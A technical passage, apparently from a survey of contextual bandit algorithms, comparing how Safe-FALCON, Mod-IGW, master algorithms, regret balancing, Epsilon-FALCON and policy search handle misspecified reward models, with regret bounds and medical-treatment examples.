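Safe-FALCON compares present rewards with past ones, which is valid only if contexts and rewards always come from one fixed distribution, as its theory assumes. If the distribution changes, average reward can fall for reasons unrelated to the model.

Suppose a severe flu season lowers every treatment's recovery rate by 0.2. The differences between treatments stay the same, so the doctor's choices are just as good and regret does not change. But the average recovery rate drops from 0.70 to 0.50, which is just below the threshold for epoch 20's own average in the example above, so the algorithm would report misspecification and stop learning. A change in the mix of patients, such as more elderly people, could have the same effect. The test on total reward would not detect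 a single bad season of this size, but only because it is so insensitive.

The test can also miss a biased model. If the bias lowers the doctor's average reward by 0.25 while recovery rates rise by 0.2 for every treatment, the net drop is only 0.05, which the test is unlikely to detect.

A false alarm is especially harmful if the change also affects which treatment is best. FALCON+ fits each model only to the previous epoch's data, so it would eventually learn from the new conditions. Safe-FALCON would instead return to a policy from the old conditions and keep it. In an earlier version of the 2024 paper, Krishnamurthy and colleagues list changes in distribution during a run as future work.

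Giving a random share of patients the old policy and the rest the new one could separate the two causes, because it would compare the policies under the same conditions. A bad season would affect both groups, but a bad model would harm only the group given the new policy. Safe-FALCON doesn't make this comparison, which would lose some reward whenever the new policy was better.

### Losses without a drop

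Some biases never cause a large drop. In the earlier example with contexts −4 and 1, LinUCB earns about 0.29 a round in either pattern it could settle into, the same as the doctor would earn by choosing arms at random. If Safe-FALCON ended up in one of these patterns, its reward would be no lower than at the start, when it was exploring almost uniformly.

The theorem allows this because B in that example is so large that √(KB) exceeds the loss of 0.21 a round. A passed test therefore means only that the algorithm has not done much worse than the best of its own past policies, which may all have been poor. The model may still be inaccurate, and the policy may still be far from optimal.

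### A permanent end to learning

Once the test has failed, no later result can reverse the decision. If the alarm was false and the class is realizable, FALCON+ would have reduced its regret per round towards zero, while Safe-FALCON keeps its fallback policy's regret. A fallback policy with a regret of 0.03 per round loses 30,000 recoveries per million patients. The theorem allows for this risk, which has a probability of at most δ.

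A correct alarm can also prevent later improvement. The fallback policy depends on a model fitted to a single past epoch, and the algorithm does not use the data that arrives after the alarm. This is enough for the theorem's bound of order √(KB), but more data might have led to a better policy within the same class, or to a richer class with a smaller bias. Safe-FALCON works with only one class and has no rule for replacing it.

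In the earlier version of their 2024 paper, Krishnamurthy and colleagues also call for more flexible epoch lengths and better use of past data. Either could help here, because when each epoch is twice as long as the last, the algorithm waits longer and longer for a new model. They make a larger change in the 2024 paper, where the algorithm responds to a failed test by moving to a more complex model class and continuing to learn.

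## What should the procedure do once the test has failed?

A failed test is evidence that the reward model is no longer accurate enough for the current γ. The algorithm can then return to an earlier exploration policy, switch to a method that uses no reward model, or move to a richer model class. The table compares these responses for a problem with four arms, B = 0.01 and a policy-class bias β of 0.05, leaving out constants.

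| Response | Guaranteed limit on the long-run loss per round | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an earlier exploration policy | √(KB) = 0.2 | All further learning |
| Learn directly which policy earns most | β = 0.05 | Speed of computation, and any policy outside the list |
| Move to a richer class | 0, if some class is realizable | Reward lost to extra exploration |

Safe-FALCON keeps an earlier policy, which works even if every available class is biased.

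### Doing without a reward model

The Robust Linear Bandit algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues switches to UCB, which ignores all features. When patients differ, UCB can only find the single treatment that works best overall. *Upper Confidence Bounds for Combining Stochastic Bandits* (2020) analyses a switch from LinUCB to UCB. The regret rate rises from √(d ln K · T) to √(KT), with regret in both cases measured only against policies that pick the same arm in every context. In the earlier example with three age groups, giving everyone the same drug cures 50% of patients, while the best policy cures 56.7%.

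A better substitute is Exp4, which ModCB uses in a modified form. Exp4 takes a list of policies, keeps a weight on each, and shifts weight towards those that earn more reward. Its regret relative to the best policy on the list is of order √(KT ln|Π|), where |Π| is the length of the list. With two drugs and three age groups there are only eight policies, so the doctor can list them all. With 50 kinds of patient there are about 10¹⁵. The regret bound would still be modest, but keeping a weight on each policy is impractical. Even in their small experiment, Foster and colleagues replaced ModCB's variant of Exp4 with a faster algorithm.

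### One exploitation parameter per class

Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) turn the move to a richer class into an algorithm called Mod-IGW ("model selection with inverse gap weighting"). It starts with a series of classes, each containing all the simpler ones, whose complexities $d_1 < d_2 < \dots$ are rounded up to powers of two.

After every epoch, the algorithm splits the new records in half and uses one half to fit a reward model by ordinary model selection. For example, it can fit a model from each class to part of that half and keep the one that best predicts the rest. The reward model can therefore come from any class, even in the first few epochs.

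The remaining decision is how far to trust this model. The algorithm computes a candidate γ for each class i,

$$\gamma_i=\max\Big(K,\;\sqrt{\frac{K}{8\,\xi_i}}\Big),$$

where $\xi_i$ is that class's estimation variance. For four arms, 262,144 records in the fitting half and $\xi_i = d_i/n$, the candidates are as follows.

| Complexity, d | Estimation variance, ξ | Candidate γ | Probability of an arm with a predicted gap of 0.1 |
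|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.00003 | 128 | 0.06 |
| 32 | 0.00012 | 64 | 0.10 |
| 128 | 0.00049 | 32 | 0.14 |

Moving to a richer class lowers γ, so the algorithm explores more. The best choice is the simplest class that is still in its safe epochs, because any richer class would make γ smaller than necessary.

### When to move up

The algorithm uses the other half of the records to check which candidates are safe. It estimates the average reward of many policies both by averaging the model's predictions for the arms each policy would choose and by inverse probability weighting of the observed rewards. Reward noise averages out of the second estimate, so a large difference between the two points to an error in the model. In the step-function example, one model's estimate for always picking arm 1 was 0.89 a round. With enough records, the weighted estimate would be close to the true value of 0.5.

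Up to constants, class i fails if the two estimates differ by more than $K/\gamma_i$. The test allows a larger difference for policies that the previous model rated poorly, because the algorithm has little data on them. In the table above, K/γ is about 0.03, 0.06 and 0.13 for the classes of complexity 8, 32 and 128, so a difference of 0.1 would rule out only the first two.

Two more checks detect disagreement between models. The first requires a policy that is best under class i's model to also have a high predicted reward under the model chosen from all classes. The second requires that no policy the algorithm may use next had a very low predicted reward in the previous epoch, because the algorithm would have collected too little data on such a policy.

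The algorithm moves to the simplest class such that it and every richer class pass all the checks. It can skip several classes at once, but it never returns to a simpler one.

### Repairing earlier under-exploration

By the time the test rules out a class, the algorithm may have used too large a γ for several epochs, because the test's threshold is looser for policies from more complex classes. The model may therefore have underestimated a good policy's reward, and the algorithm may have collected little data on that policy. Lowering γ does not fix this immediately, because the next model is still fit to data that underrepresents the policy.

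ModCB restarts its bandit algorithm from scratch when it moves up a class. Mod-IGW instead carries on and stops doubling the epoch length for a few epochs, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call self-correction. The number of epochs it holds at the same length is

$$\log_2\log_2\!\big(\gamma_1/\gamma_i\big),$$

rounded up, where $\gamma_1$ is the candidate for the simplest class and $\gamma_i$ the one for the new class.

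| Complexity of the new class relative to the simplest | γ₁/γᵢ | Epochs held at the same length |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 | 0 |
| 16 times | 4 | 1 |
| 256 times | 16 | 2 |
| 65,536 times | 256 | 3 |

So few epochs are enough because each one reduces the remaining problem to roughly its square root. Suppose the model predicts a regret of ηK/γ for a policy that is actually optimal. Inverse gap weighting still picks that policy's arms often enough that the average of 1/p is at most K(1 + η). If γ now matches the model's true error, the squared error is at most K/(4γ²). By the inequality that links two policies, the next model's estimate for the good policy is then off by at most

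$$\sqrt{K(1+\eta)\cdot\frac{K}{4\gamma^2}}=\frac{\sqrt{1+\eta}}{2}\cdot\frac{K}{\gamma}.$$

An excess of 16 therefore shrinks to about 4 and then to about 2, up to constants. A more accurate estimate leads the algorithm to try the good policy more often, which gives the next model better data on that policy.

The proof's bound on this improvement does not depend on epoch length, so the main benefit of holding that length fixed seems to be a shorter repair. If the test fails after an epoch of 1,024 rounds, three more epochs of the same length take 3,072 rounds, while three epochs that keep doubling would take 14,336.

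A rough calculation shows how much a restart increases regret. Suppose the test fails after 16,000 rounds and the algorithm moves to a class with d = 20, again with four arms. An algorithm that had used this class from the start would have a total regret of about √(KdT), or 1,130 after 16,000 rounds and 1,600 after 32,000, so it would add only about 470 in the second half. A restarted algorithm would add about 1,130 in the same period because it has to repeat the early exploration. The goal of self-correction is to keep the added regret close to 470.

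### The regret bound

Theorem 1 covers any two classes i ≤ j, provided that the test has not ruled out class j by round T. For ρ = 1, which includes linear functions, and up to constants and logarithms, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\text{Regret}_T\;\lesssim\;\omega^2\,\frac{K\,d_{i-1}}{\beta_{i-1}^2}\;+\;\beta_j\,T\;+\;\sqrt{\frac{d_j}{d_i}}\,\sqrt{K\,d_j\,T}.$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the policy-class bias of class $j$, and $\omega \ge 2$ measures how hard it is to detect misspecification in the given series of classes. The bound holds for every permitted pair $i$ and $j$ at once, so the smallest value applies. The algorithm can run without $\omega$ or the minimizing pair as inputs.

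The term with ω bounds how long the test takes to rule out class i − 1. The proof assumes the worst-case loss of 1 in every round of this period. For i = 1 there is no simpler class to rule out, so the term is zero.

The term $\beta_j T$ is the total loss from class j's policy-class bias.

The last term is the regret from learning. In it, √(K d_j T) is the best possible rate for an algorithm that knows class j is realizable. The factor √(d_j/d_i) accounts for policies in class j that the algorithm may have explored too little while using the γ of class i. It equals 1 when i = j.

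When i and j are both the smallest realizable class, the policy-class bias is zero, so regret grows like √(KdT) after a period of fixed length. The algorithm would have achieved the same rate if the analyst had told it the right class in advance. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call such a guarantee costless.

Before that, simpler classes can give a better bound because the algorithm aims for the simplest class whose variance dominates the bias. The abstract describes this class correctly, but one sentence in the paper's discussion of the theorem swaps "bias" and "variance".

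### How long detection takes

The paper also proves that the test will not rule out a class before about d/B rounds, which is when bias overtakes estimation variance. Under the theorem's assumptions, the test rules the class out by about Kd/β² rounds. For K = 4, d = 10, B = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the test rules the class out between about 1,000 and 16,000 rounds.

The upper limit is the point where βT equals √(KdT), beyond which the policy-class bias adds more regret than learning does. The table shows the bound for this class with i = j = 1.

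| Rounds, T | Loss from policy-class bias, βT | Cost of learning, √(KdT) | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 0.25 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 400 | 0.15 |
| 16,000 | 800 | 800 | 0.10 |
| 64,000 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 0.075 |

The bound per round is still falling at 64,000 rounds, but it cannot fall below 0.05 while the algorithm uses this class.

A smaller β means a later upper limit. If β is zero, as in the step-function example, the test may never rule out the class, but the theorem still limits the loss to what is normally incurred while learning. FALCON+ has no such limit on its loss in that example, because it never checks whether its model's estimates of other policies are right.

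The figure of 16,000 is useful for comparing problems, but it does not predict how many rounds detection will take. The complexities at least double from one class to the next, so ω² is at least 4, which raises the limit to at least 64,000. The proof also multiplies this limit by about 8 million and by the constant in the formula for ξ. If that constant is 1, the proven limit is above 500 billion rounds, even without the logarithms. Detection would probably come much sooner in practice, because the proof combines many worst cases, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues report no simulations of Mod-IGW.

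Some evidence from related algorithms suggests that thresholds taken from theory can perform poorly. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025) compares two methods that choose among several learning algorithms and test each for misspecification. One sets its threshold from theoretical regret bounds, and the other estimates it from the rewards observed so far. Their performance differed drastically, and the paper argues for estimating thresholds from data.

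### An open problem with a negative answer

Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo (2020), in *Open Problem*, had asked whether costless model selection is possible in contextual bandits. They posed the question at the 2020 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) and offered $300 for the first solution. Given a series of classes, each containing the one before, they wanted an algorithm whose regret grows like

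$$T^{\alpha}\,(\ln|\mathcal F_*|)^{1-\alpha}$$

for some α from 1/2 up to but not including 1. Here $|\mathcal F_*|$ is the number of models in the smallest realizable class, which the algorithm does not know. Another version of the problem uses classes of policies and does not assume realizability.

The exponents have to add up to 1. Otherwise, the guarantee can be useless for a class that is learnable on its own. For example, it is easy to get a regret of √T · ln|Π| by running Exp4 with suitable starting weights. If T is a million and ln|Π| is 1,000, this bound is a million, the largest possible loss. An algorithm that knew the right class would lose only about √(T · 1,000) ≈ 32,000, ignoring the number of arms.

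In a bandit problem, the learner has to give up reward to find out whether a richer class is worth using. If it could see the rewards of all arms in every round, it would lose almost no reward by not knowing the class.

*The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits* (Marinov and Zimmert, 2021) proved that this drawback is sometimes unavoidable. In medical terms, its counterexample has three treatments, and every patient has k yes-or-no markers, each equally likely to be yes or no. Exactly one of treatments 1 and 2 would cure each patient. The small class contains only the policy that always gives treatment 3. The large class adds k policies, each of which uses one marker to choose between treatments 1 and 2.

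Either no marker matters and every marker policy cures 50% of patients, or exactly one marker matters and the policy that uses it cures 55%. Treatment 3 has a reward of 0.525 for every patient, so it is better than using an irrelevant marker but worse than using the right one.

Only treatments 1 and 2 provide any information, and giving either one shows how all k marker policies would have done for that patient. If no marker matters, each use of these treatments loses 0.025 on average, so an algorithm with low regret relative to the small class can try them only a limited number of times.

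Finding the right marker takes a number of trials proportional to ln k. One might hope that finding out whether any marker matters is much cheaper, as in ModCB's test for linear classes, which needs only about √d samples. Marinov and Zimmert prove that it is not. With ln k = 100, even 500 trials are not enough. For any test, there is at least one marker whose effect makes an alarm hardly more likely than if no marker mattered. (This version of the result requires the algorithm to decide on a trial before it sees the patient's markers.)

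Guaranteeing lower regret relative to the small class can mean higher regret relative to the large class. If an algorithm guarantees a regret of C√T relative to the small class, where C is any number the analyst chooses, its regret relative to the large class can be as high as order (ln|Π|/C)√T. For example, with ln|Π| = 100 and ignoring constants, choosing C = 1 gives √T for the small class and up to 100√T for the large class, while choosing C = 10 gives up to 10√T for both.

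| C | Regret relative to the small class | Regret relative to the large class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | √T | 100√T |
| 10 | 10√T | 10√T |

An algorithm that used only the large class from the start would also have a regret of 10√T, so matching that rate means giving up the whole advantage of the small class. Marinov and Zimmert also give an algorithm that achieves every point on this trade-off, up to factors for the number of arms and classes. When the distributions are fixed, they prove the full trade-off only for algorithms that choose a policy before seeing the context. But they show that no algorithm of any kind can give the guarantee Foster and colleagues asked for.

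### The two assumptions behind Mod-IGW

Krishnamurthy and colleagues consider this result too pessimistic, because an analyst has no need to jump from one very simple class to one enormous class. They make two assumptions, both of which use the number ω from the theorem:

1. Complexity increases gradually. For every class up to the smallest realizable one, there is a richer class that is at most ω times as complex.
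2. Returns diminish. Each time the complexity grows by a factor of up to ω, the reward of the best available policy rises by no more than it did the time before.

Together, these make a bias detectable early. If a class has a policy-class bias of β, the richer classes must make up that amount in a limited number of steps, and the first step brings the largest gain. The class that provides this gain is only slightly more complex, so the algorithm can evaluate that class's policies with the data it already collects.

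The gain can still be much smaller than β. If β is 0.05 and the realizable class has a complexity of 1,024, there may be ten steps, each with a gain of only 0.005. Since detection time is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, the 16,000 rounds in the earlier example could become 1.6 million. This factor of 100 is easy to miss in the theorem because it is among the logarithmic factors.

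The analyst can usually satisfy the assumption of gradual complexity by adding intermediate classes, but that would not help in the counterexample. An intermediate class might contain e⁵⁰ of the e¹⁰⁰ marker policies, but if the analyst chose them at random, the chance of including the right one would be e⁻⁵⁰. The best available reward would almost certainly stay the same until the last class and then jump. The argument therefore depends mostly on the assumption of diminishing returns.

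Krishnamurthy and colleagues support that assumption by citing neural networks, whose prediction error falls more and more slowly as they grow, and similar patterns in decision trees. This evidence is only indirect, because the assumption concerns the reward of the best policy, and better predictions do not always change decisions. In the example with three age groups, models that ignore age can achieve a cure rate of 50%, straight-line models 53.3% and curved models 56.7%. The two gains are equal, so the assumption just holds.

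It can fail when two pieces of information are useful only in combination. Suppose two gene variants occur independently, each in half of patients. A new drug cures 70% of patients who have exactly one of the variants and 30% of everyone else, while an old drug cures 50% of all patients.

| Model class | Complexity | Cure rate of the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores both variants | 1 | 50% |
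| Uses one variant | 2 | 50% |
| Uses both variants and their combination | 4 | 60% |

Returns do not diminish with ω = 2, because the first doubling of complexity adds nothing and the second adds ten percentage points. They do diminish with ω = 4, because a single step from complexity 1 to 4 brings the full gain, but the detection time then includes a factor of 16 instead of 4. A large enough ω always makes both assumptions true, though the detection term may then be too large to be useful. Choosing i = 1 avoids that term and gives a regret of order √(d*/d₁)·√(Kd*T), which is one point on Marinov and Zimmert's trade-off. Here d* is the complexity of the smallest realizable class.

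An earlier version of Mod-IGW, from *Optimal Model Selection in Contextual Bandits with Many Classes via Offline Oracles* (Krishnamurthy and Athey, 2021), obtained the optimal rate under different conditions. Either the experiment had to last at least about d³ rounds, or no policy could make a misspecified class seem well specified. The step-function example violates the second condition because straight lines fit the data perfectly under the optimal policy. The experiment would then have to meet the first condition, which for d = 100 means running for at least about a million rounds.

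### If every class is biased

Both versions of Mod-IGW assume that at least one class is realizable. If none is, the test may eventually reject even the richest class, and the algorithm has no rule for what to do next. Krishnamurthy and Athey argue that the assumption is not very strict because their analysis also works for an infinite sequence of classes. But such a sequence can come ever closer to the truth without containing it. For example, if a treatment suddenly stops working at age 50, no polynomial in age reproduces the jump exactly.

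*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) considers linear models when none of them is exactly right and the goal is to identify a good arm at the end of an experiment, rather than to keep regret low during it. The guarantee is only that the chosen arm is within order √d · ε of the best one, where d is the number of features and ε is the uniform error. Adding features never increases ε, but it can still weaken the guarantee because d grows. For example, √d · ε is 0.1 with 100 features and an error of 0.01, but 0.16 with 400 features and an error of 0.008.

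An analyst could combine two of the responses by trying richer classes in turn and returning to an earlier exploration policy if the richest class fails. Krishnamurthy and colleagues do not analyse this combination.

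## Can the procedure be protected without detecting anything?

All the responses above begin with a failed test, and a test may not fail for tens of thousands of rounds. Other algorithms limit the damage from the start. This would be easy if the analyst knew the size of the bias, because the algorithm could stop raising γ at the right level. The methods below differ mainly in how they handle not knowing that level.

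### Several copies with different guesses

In their 2020 paper on adapting to misspecification, Foster and colleagues run several copies of one algorithm, each with a different guess of the misspecification level ε. This level is in the same units as √B but uses the arm with the largest error in each context. A copy with the guess ε′ caps γ at √K/ε′. With four arms, the cap is 20 for a guess of 0.1 and 200 for a guess of 0.01.

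Earlier algorithms needed ε as an input, but ε does not appear to be estimable without knowing the true average rewards. If an algorithm instead started with a small guess and doubled it whenever the data showed it was too small, it would therefore have no clear signal for when to double.

Foster and colleagues therefore run several copies of the procedure at once, each with a different guess at ε. For a million rounds they use 13 copies, with guesses of about 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and so on, each smaller than the last by a factor of e ≈ 2.7. With four arms, the corresponding caps on γ are about 5, 15, 40 and so on up to 885,000, which is effectively no cap. Unless ε is trivially small, one guess is within a factor of e of the true value, and an error of that size raises the bias term in the regret bound by at most about half.

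A master algorithm treats the copies as the arms of a bandit problem. In each round it draws one copy at random, and that copy chooses the treatment and learns from the outcome. The master then raises the probability of drawing copies that obtain more reward.

The difficulty is that a copy learns only in the rounds it gets. The right copy may look poor early on, receive fewer rounds, and then improve too slowly to recover. Suppose there are M copies, and let ρ be one divided by the lowest probability that the master has given the right copy. The total regret is then at most the sum of two parts, on average:

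$$\underbrace{4\sqrt{2MT}+(2\sqrt M-\sqrt\rho)\,R}_{\text{master}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sqrt\rho\,R+\text{cost of the bias}}_{\text{right copy}}$$

Here R is, up to a constant, the regret the copy would have from learning alone. If the lowest probability is 1%, √ρ is 10, and this regret could be ten times as high. Foster and colleagues design the master so that its own bound contains the same amount with a minus sign, which cancels it.

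To make them cancel, the analyst has to give the master the value of R in advance. This is possible because all the copies use the same model class, so R depends on the class and the number of rounds but not on ε. If the copies used classes of different sizes, the right value of R would be unknown. A master can therefore handle an unknown ε with little extra regret, while choosing between classes can add regret that Marinov and Zimmert proved is unavoidable.

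For linear rewards with d features, the total regret is of order

$$d\sqrt T+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T$$

up to logarithms. With d = 20, ε = 0.01 and a million rounds, the terms are 20,000 and about 45,000. The bias term overtakes the learning term at about 200,000 rounds and stays at about 0.045 per round. An algorithm that knew ε in advance would have the same rate.

The method also allows contexts to arrive in any order, as long as the order does not depend on the algorithm's choices. If more elderly patients begin to arrive, the guarantee still holds, whereas Safe-FALCON could wrongly flag the change as misspecification. However, the average reward of each arm in each context has to stay the same, so a flu season that lowers recovery rates for every kind of patient would violate the assumptions.

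However, the method needs an online regression procedure, which updates its model every round and predicts well on any sequence of records. FALCON+ and Safe-FALCON need only ordinary regression. In the Safe-FALCON paper, Krishnamurthy and colleagues add that a master algorithm has to maintain all the copies and increases regret over T rounds by a factor of about √(ln T), or about 3.7 for a million rounds, even if the class is realizable.

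### Dropping a learner that earns too little

*Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues, 2020) combines learning algorithms in a way that comes closer to a test. The analyst gives each learner $i$ a candidate regret bound $R_i(n)$, which may or may not be a correct limit on its total regret after $n$ rounds of use. For a copy with the guess $\varepsilon_i$, the bound could be $a\sqrt{n} + b\varepsilon_i n$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants.

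In each round, the algorithm uses the learner whose candidate bound is currently lowest. This keeps the bounds roughly equal, so if they are all correct, the total regret is at most about M times that of the best learner. But a learner with an optimistic bound gets most of the rounds, which is risky if the bound is wrong.

After every round, the algorithm therefore computes two limits on the average reward of the best policy. If learner i's bound is correct, the best policy can earn at most learner i's average reward, plus its regret bound per round, plus a margin for chance. The best policy must also earn at least as much as any other learner j, minus a margin for chance. The algorithm drops learner i if these limits contradict each other:

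$$\bar r_i+\frac{R_i(n_i)}{n_i}+\text{margin}_i\;<\;\bar r_j-\text{margin}_j.$$

Suppose an optimistic learner has the candidate bound √n and a cautious one has √n + 0.05n. The optimistic learner's patients recover at a rate of 0.60 and the cautious learner's at 0.68. The margins in the table come from the paper's formula, with δ = 0.05 and the formula's unspecified constant set to 1.

| Rounds used by the optimistic learner | Rounds used by the cautious learner | Upper limit from the optimistic learner | Lower limit from the cautious learner | Result |
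|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,400 | 1,600 | 0.629 | 0.620 | Keep both |
| 30,625 | 2,500 | 0.620 | 0.632 | Drop the optimistic learner |

Pacchiano and colleagues call this rule a misspecification test. Like Safe-FALCON's test, it compares an average reward with a cautious estimate of what another policy would earn, and allows for regret and bad luck. But it checks a learner's regret bound, which can fail for reasons other than a biased model class.

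The algorithm also compares learners that it uses during the same period. A bad flu season would lower both averages, so it would probably cause fewer false alarms than it does in Safe-FALCON. The theory does not guarantee this, because it assumes a fixed distribution, and because the learners' shares of the rounds can change over time. When the algorithm drops one learner, the others can also keep learning.

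*Upper Confidence Bounds for Combining Stochastic Bandits* uses a test that needs no second learner. It drops a learner if its rewards fall too far below its own running average. A learner with a correct bound should pass, because its running average can exceed the best policy's reward only by chance, and its total shortfall from that reward is within the bound. A learner that is equally poor throughout would also pass, but the master rarely chooses it because its average is low.

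With M guesses of ε, Pacchiano and colleagues show that the regret is at most about M times that of the best learner with a correct bound, up to logarithmic factors. For 13 copies, this multiplies both the bias term and the learning term by about 13. In the bound for Foster and colleagues' master algorithm, the number of copies multiplies only the learning term, by about √13 ≈ 3.6.

Here too, the guarantee is weaker for choosing between classes than for choosing between guesses of ε. If a correct learner's candidate bound is proportional to d√T, the general guarantee can grow like d²√T. The extra factor of d disappears for guesses of ε because the √n term is the same for every learner.

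### Reserving rounds for uniform sampling

Epsilon-FALCON, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues propose in their paper on contextual bandits beyond realizability, addresses the lopsided data by picking arms uniformly at random in a fixed share u of each epoch's rounds. In the remaining rounds, it uses inverse gap weighting, with γ rising on the usual schedule.

At the end of an epoch, the algorithm

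1. finds the model with the smallest sum of squared residuals on the uniform rounds,
2. keeps every model in the class whose sum on those rounds is larger by at most an allowance of order d ln(m/δ),
3. picks from these the model that best fits the remaining rounds of the epoch.

The reward noise mostly cancels, as in ModCB's comparison of two classes. The model that would be best with unlimited uniform data stays on the list with high probability. The final model also comes from the list, so the two models cannot be far apart once there are enough uniform rounds.

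In the step-function example, fitting arm 1's rewards on lopsided data gives a flat line at 1, while fitting them on uniform data gives the line 1.5x − 0.25. On uniform data, the flat line's mean squared error for arm 1 is 0.5 and the other line's is 0.0625. Half of the uniform rounds use arm 1, so the flat line's extra error is about 0.22 per uniform round. For epoch 10, with four coefficients, δ = 0.05 and the paper's constant set to 1, the allowance is about 40, so around 185 uniform rounds are enough to exclude the flat line, ignoring chance variation.

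The protection has a permanent cost. Let b be the squared error of the best model when arms are chosen uniformly. Apart from the usual cost of learning, the regret per round is of order

$$u+K\sqrt{\frac{b}{\sqrt u}}.$$

With four arms and b = 0.0001, and leaving out constants, different values of u give the following costs.

| Share of uniform rounds, u | Cost of uniform sampling | Cost of the bias | Total per round |
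|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.225 | 0.226 |
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.101 | 0.126 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.260 |

The best share is proportional to $K^{4/5}b^{2/5}$, and the resulting loss per round is of the same order. But the analyst has to know b to choose this share. If the class is realizable, the algorithm doesn't need the uniform rounds but still loses up to u per round forever because of them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest estimating b, or letting a master algorithm choose between several values of u.

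The analysis also requires a convex model class, meaning that the class contains the average of any two of its models. Linear functions satisfy this, but regression stumps do not. For convex classes, an algorithm can solve the constrained problem with a series of weighted regressions.

### Searching over policies instead

Some algorithms avoid the problem by assuming no reward model. The analyst chooses a set of policies Π, and the algorithm looks for the one with the highest reward. Exp4 must track every policy in the set. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe ILTCB, a 2014 algorithm that tracks far fewer. In each epoch it builds a probability distribution over on the order of ln|Π| policies. In the earlier example with about 10¹⁵ policies, ln|Π| is about 35.

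The hard part is finding those policies. For each one, the algorithm has to solve

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sum_{s}\hat r_s(\pi(x_s)),$$

where $\hat r_s(a)$ is an estimate of the reward that arm a would have earned in round s. With a single feature, such as an age threshold, it could try every possible cutoff. With many features this is generally intractable. A small change in a rule's coefficients may leave every decision the same or suddenly flip some of them, so the total gives little indication of which way to adjust the rule. Squared error in linear regression changes smoothly, which makes the best model easy to find.

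Researchers nicknamed the task of building this distribution "the Monster", hence the title of the paper that introduced FALCON+, *Bypassing the Monster*. In practice, programs solve the task approximately. One variant, Online Cover, stops after a fixed number of policies, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues know of no theoretical guarantee for it.

If Π contains the policies that a model class induces, the long-run loss per round is at most the policy-class bias β. β is at most √(2KB) and can be zero, as in the step-function example. Policy search's guarantee under misspecification is therefore at least as good as the others, up to constants. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs.

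Another way to avoid a parametric model is to divide the contexts into small cells and run a separate bandit algorithm in each. This assumes that rewards change smoothly with the context. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features, so dividing each of ten features into ten intervals gives ten billion cells.

### How these methods compare with testing

The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

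| Method | What the analyst must supply | Computing cost | Long-run loss per round from misspecification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-FALCON's test | The estimation variance ξ, including constants | One regression per epoch | √(KB) |
| Master over copies | The number of rounds and a regret bound for online regression | About ln T copies and a model update every round | ε√K |
| Regret balancing | A candidate regret bound for each learner, with at least one correct | M learners, with one update per round | Up to M times that of the best learner with a correct bound |
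| Epsilon-FALCON | The share u, which depends on b at its best value, and a convex class | One constrained regression per epoch | u + K√(b/√u) |
| Policy search | A set of policies | Repeated classification problems, generally intractable | β |

For the master, ε is at least as large as √B because ε is defined using the worst arm in each context separately. The guarantees for the test and the master are otherwise very similar, so a good worst-case rate does not require detection. Safe-FALCON's advantages are that it needs only ordinary regression and has no extra logarithmic factor under realizability, while the master's are that it keeps learning and tolerates changes in the mix of contexts.

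Epsilon-FALCON is weaker than both in theory. The Safe-FALCON paper gives Epsilon-FALCON's loss per round, in terms of B, as order (KB)^{2/5} when the analyst knows the bias. With four arms and B = 0.0001, this is about 0.044, compared with 0.02 for √(KB).

Unlike a master, a failed test also provides explicit evidence against the model class, which may prompt the analyst to look for a better one. If a master settles on a copy with a large guess, that may suggest a large bias, but a copy can also be selected by chance or because heavier exploration happened to help.

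### The loss that no method avoids

In every row of the table, the loss per round can stay the same no matter how much data arrives. Two lower bounds show that this is unavoidable for large groups of algorithms.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues construct a problem with K equally common types of context and K arms. Suppose, for example, that a disease has four equally common subtypes and four treatments. Each treatment gives a benefit of 0.4 to patients with the matching subtype and none to anyone else. The models in the class ignore the subtype and predict one number for each treatment.

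The best policy matches treatments to subtypes and earns 0.4 per patient. A policy based on this class cannot distinguish between patients, so any treatment it gives earns 0.1 on average, for a loss of 0.3. The best model predicts 0.1 for every treatment. This is off by 0.3 for a quarter of patients and by 0.1 for the rest, so

$$B=\tfrac14(0.3)^2+\tfrac34(0.1)^2=0.03,\qquad \sqrt{(K-1)B}=\sqrt{3\times0.03}=0.3.$$

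Scaling the benefit gives the same relation for other values of B up to 1/(2K). The loss per round is therefore exactly √((K − 1)B), which is of order √(KB), as in Safe-FALCON's upper bound.

The theorem covers every algorithm that chooses arms using a model in the class or a random mixture of such models. This includes greedy choice, ε-greedy, FALCON+, Safe-FALCON and Thompson sampling. Krishnamurthy and colleagues extend the argument only informally to algorithms such as LinUCB, whose choices become greedy in the long run.

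The rewards in this example have no noise, so more data or better exploration would not help. Knowing that the class is biased would help only if the algorithm then used a different class. A doctor who kept a separate record for each subtype could find all the best treatments after 16 trials, one for each combination. The loss is entirely policy-class bias, so the example does not show that √(KB) is unavoidable when β is zero.

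A second lower bound concerns how hard it is to find a good arm even though the class can represent the right choice. Foster and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz that regret for linear rewards must grow at least like d√T + ε√d·T in the worst case, where ε is the uniform error. The master's upper bound matches this up to logarithms. Lattimore and colleagues also gave an algorithm that reaches this rate if it knows ε, so not knowing ε adds little to the worst-case regret.

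A needle-in-a-haystack example shows where a factor like √d can come from. Suppose there are a million arms, each described by 1,000 random features, each +1 or −1. One arm has an average reward of 0.1 and the others have zero. A linear model can predict exactly 0.1 for the good arm if its coefficients are that arm's features, suitably scaled.

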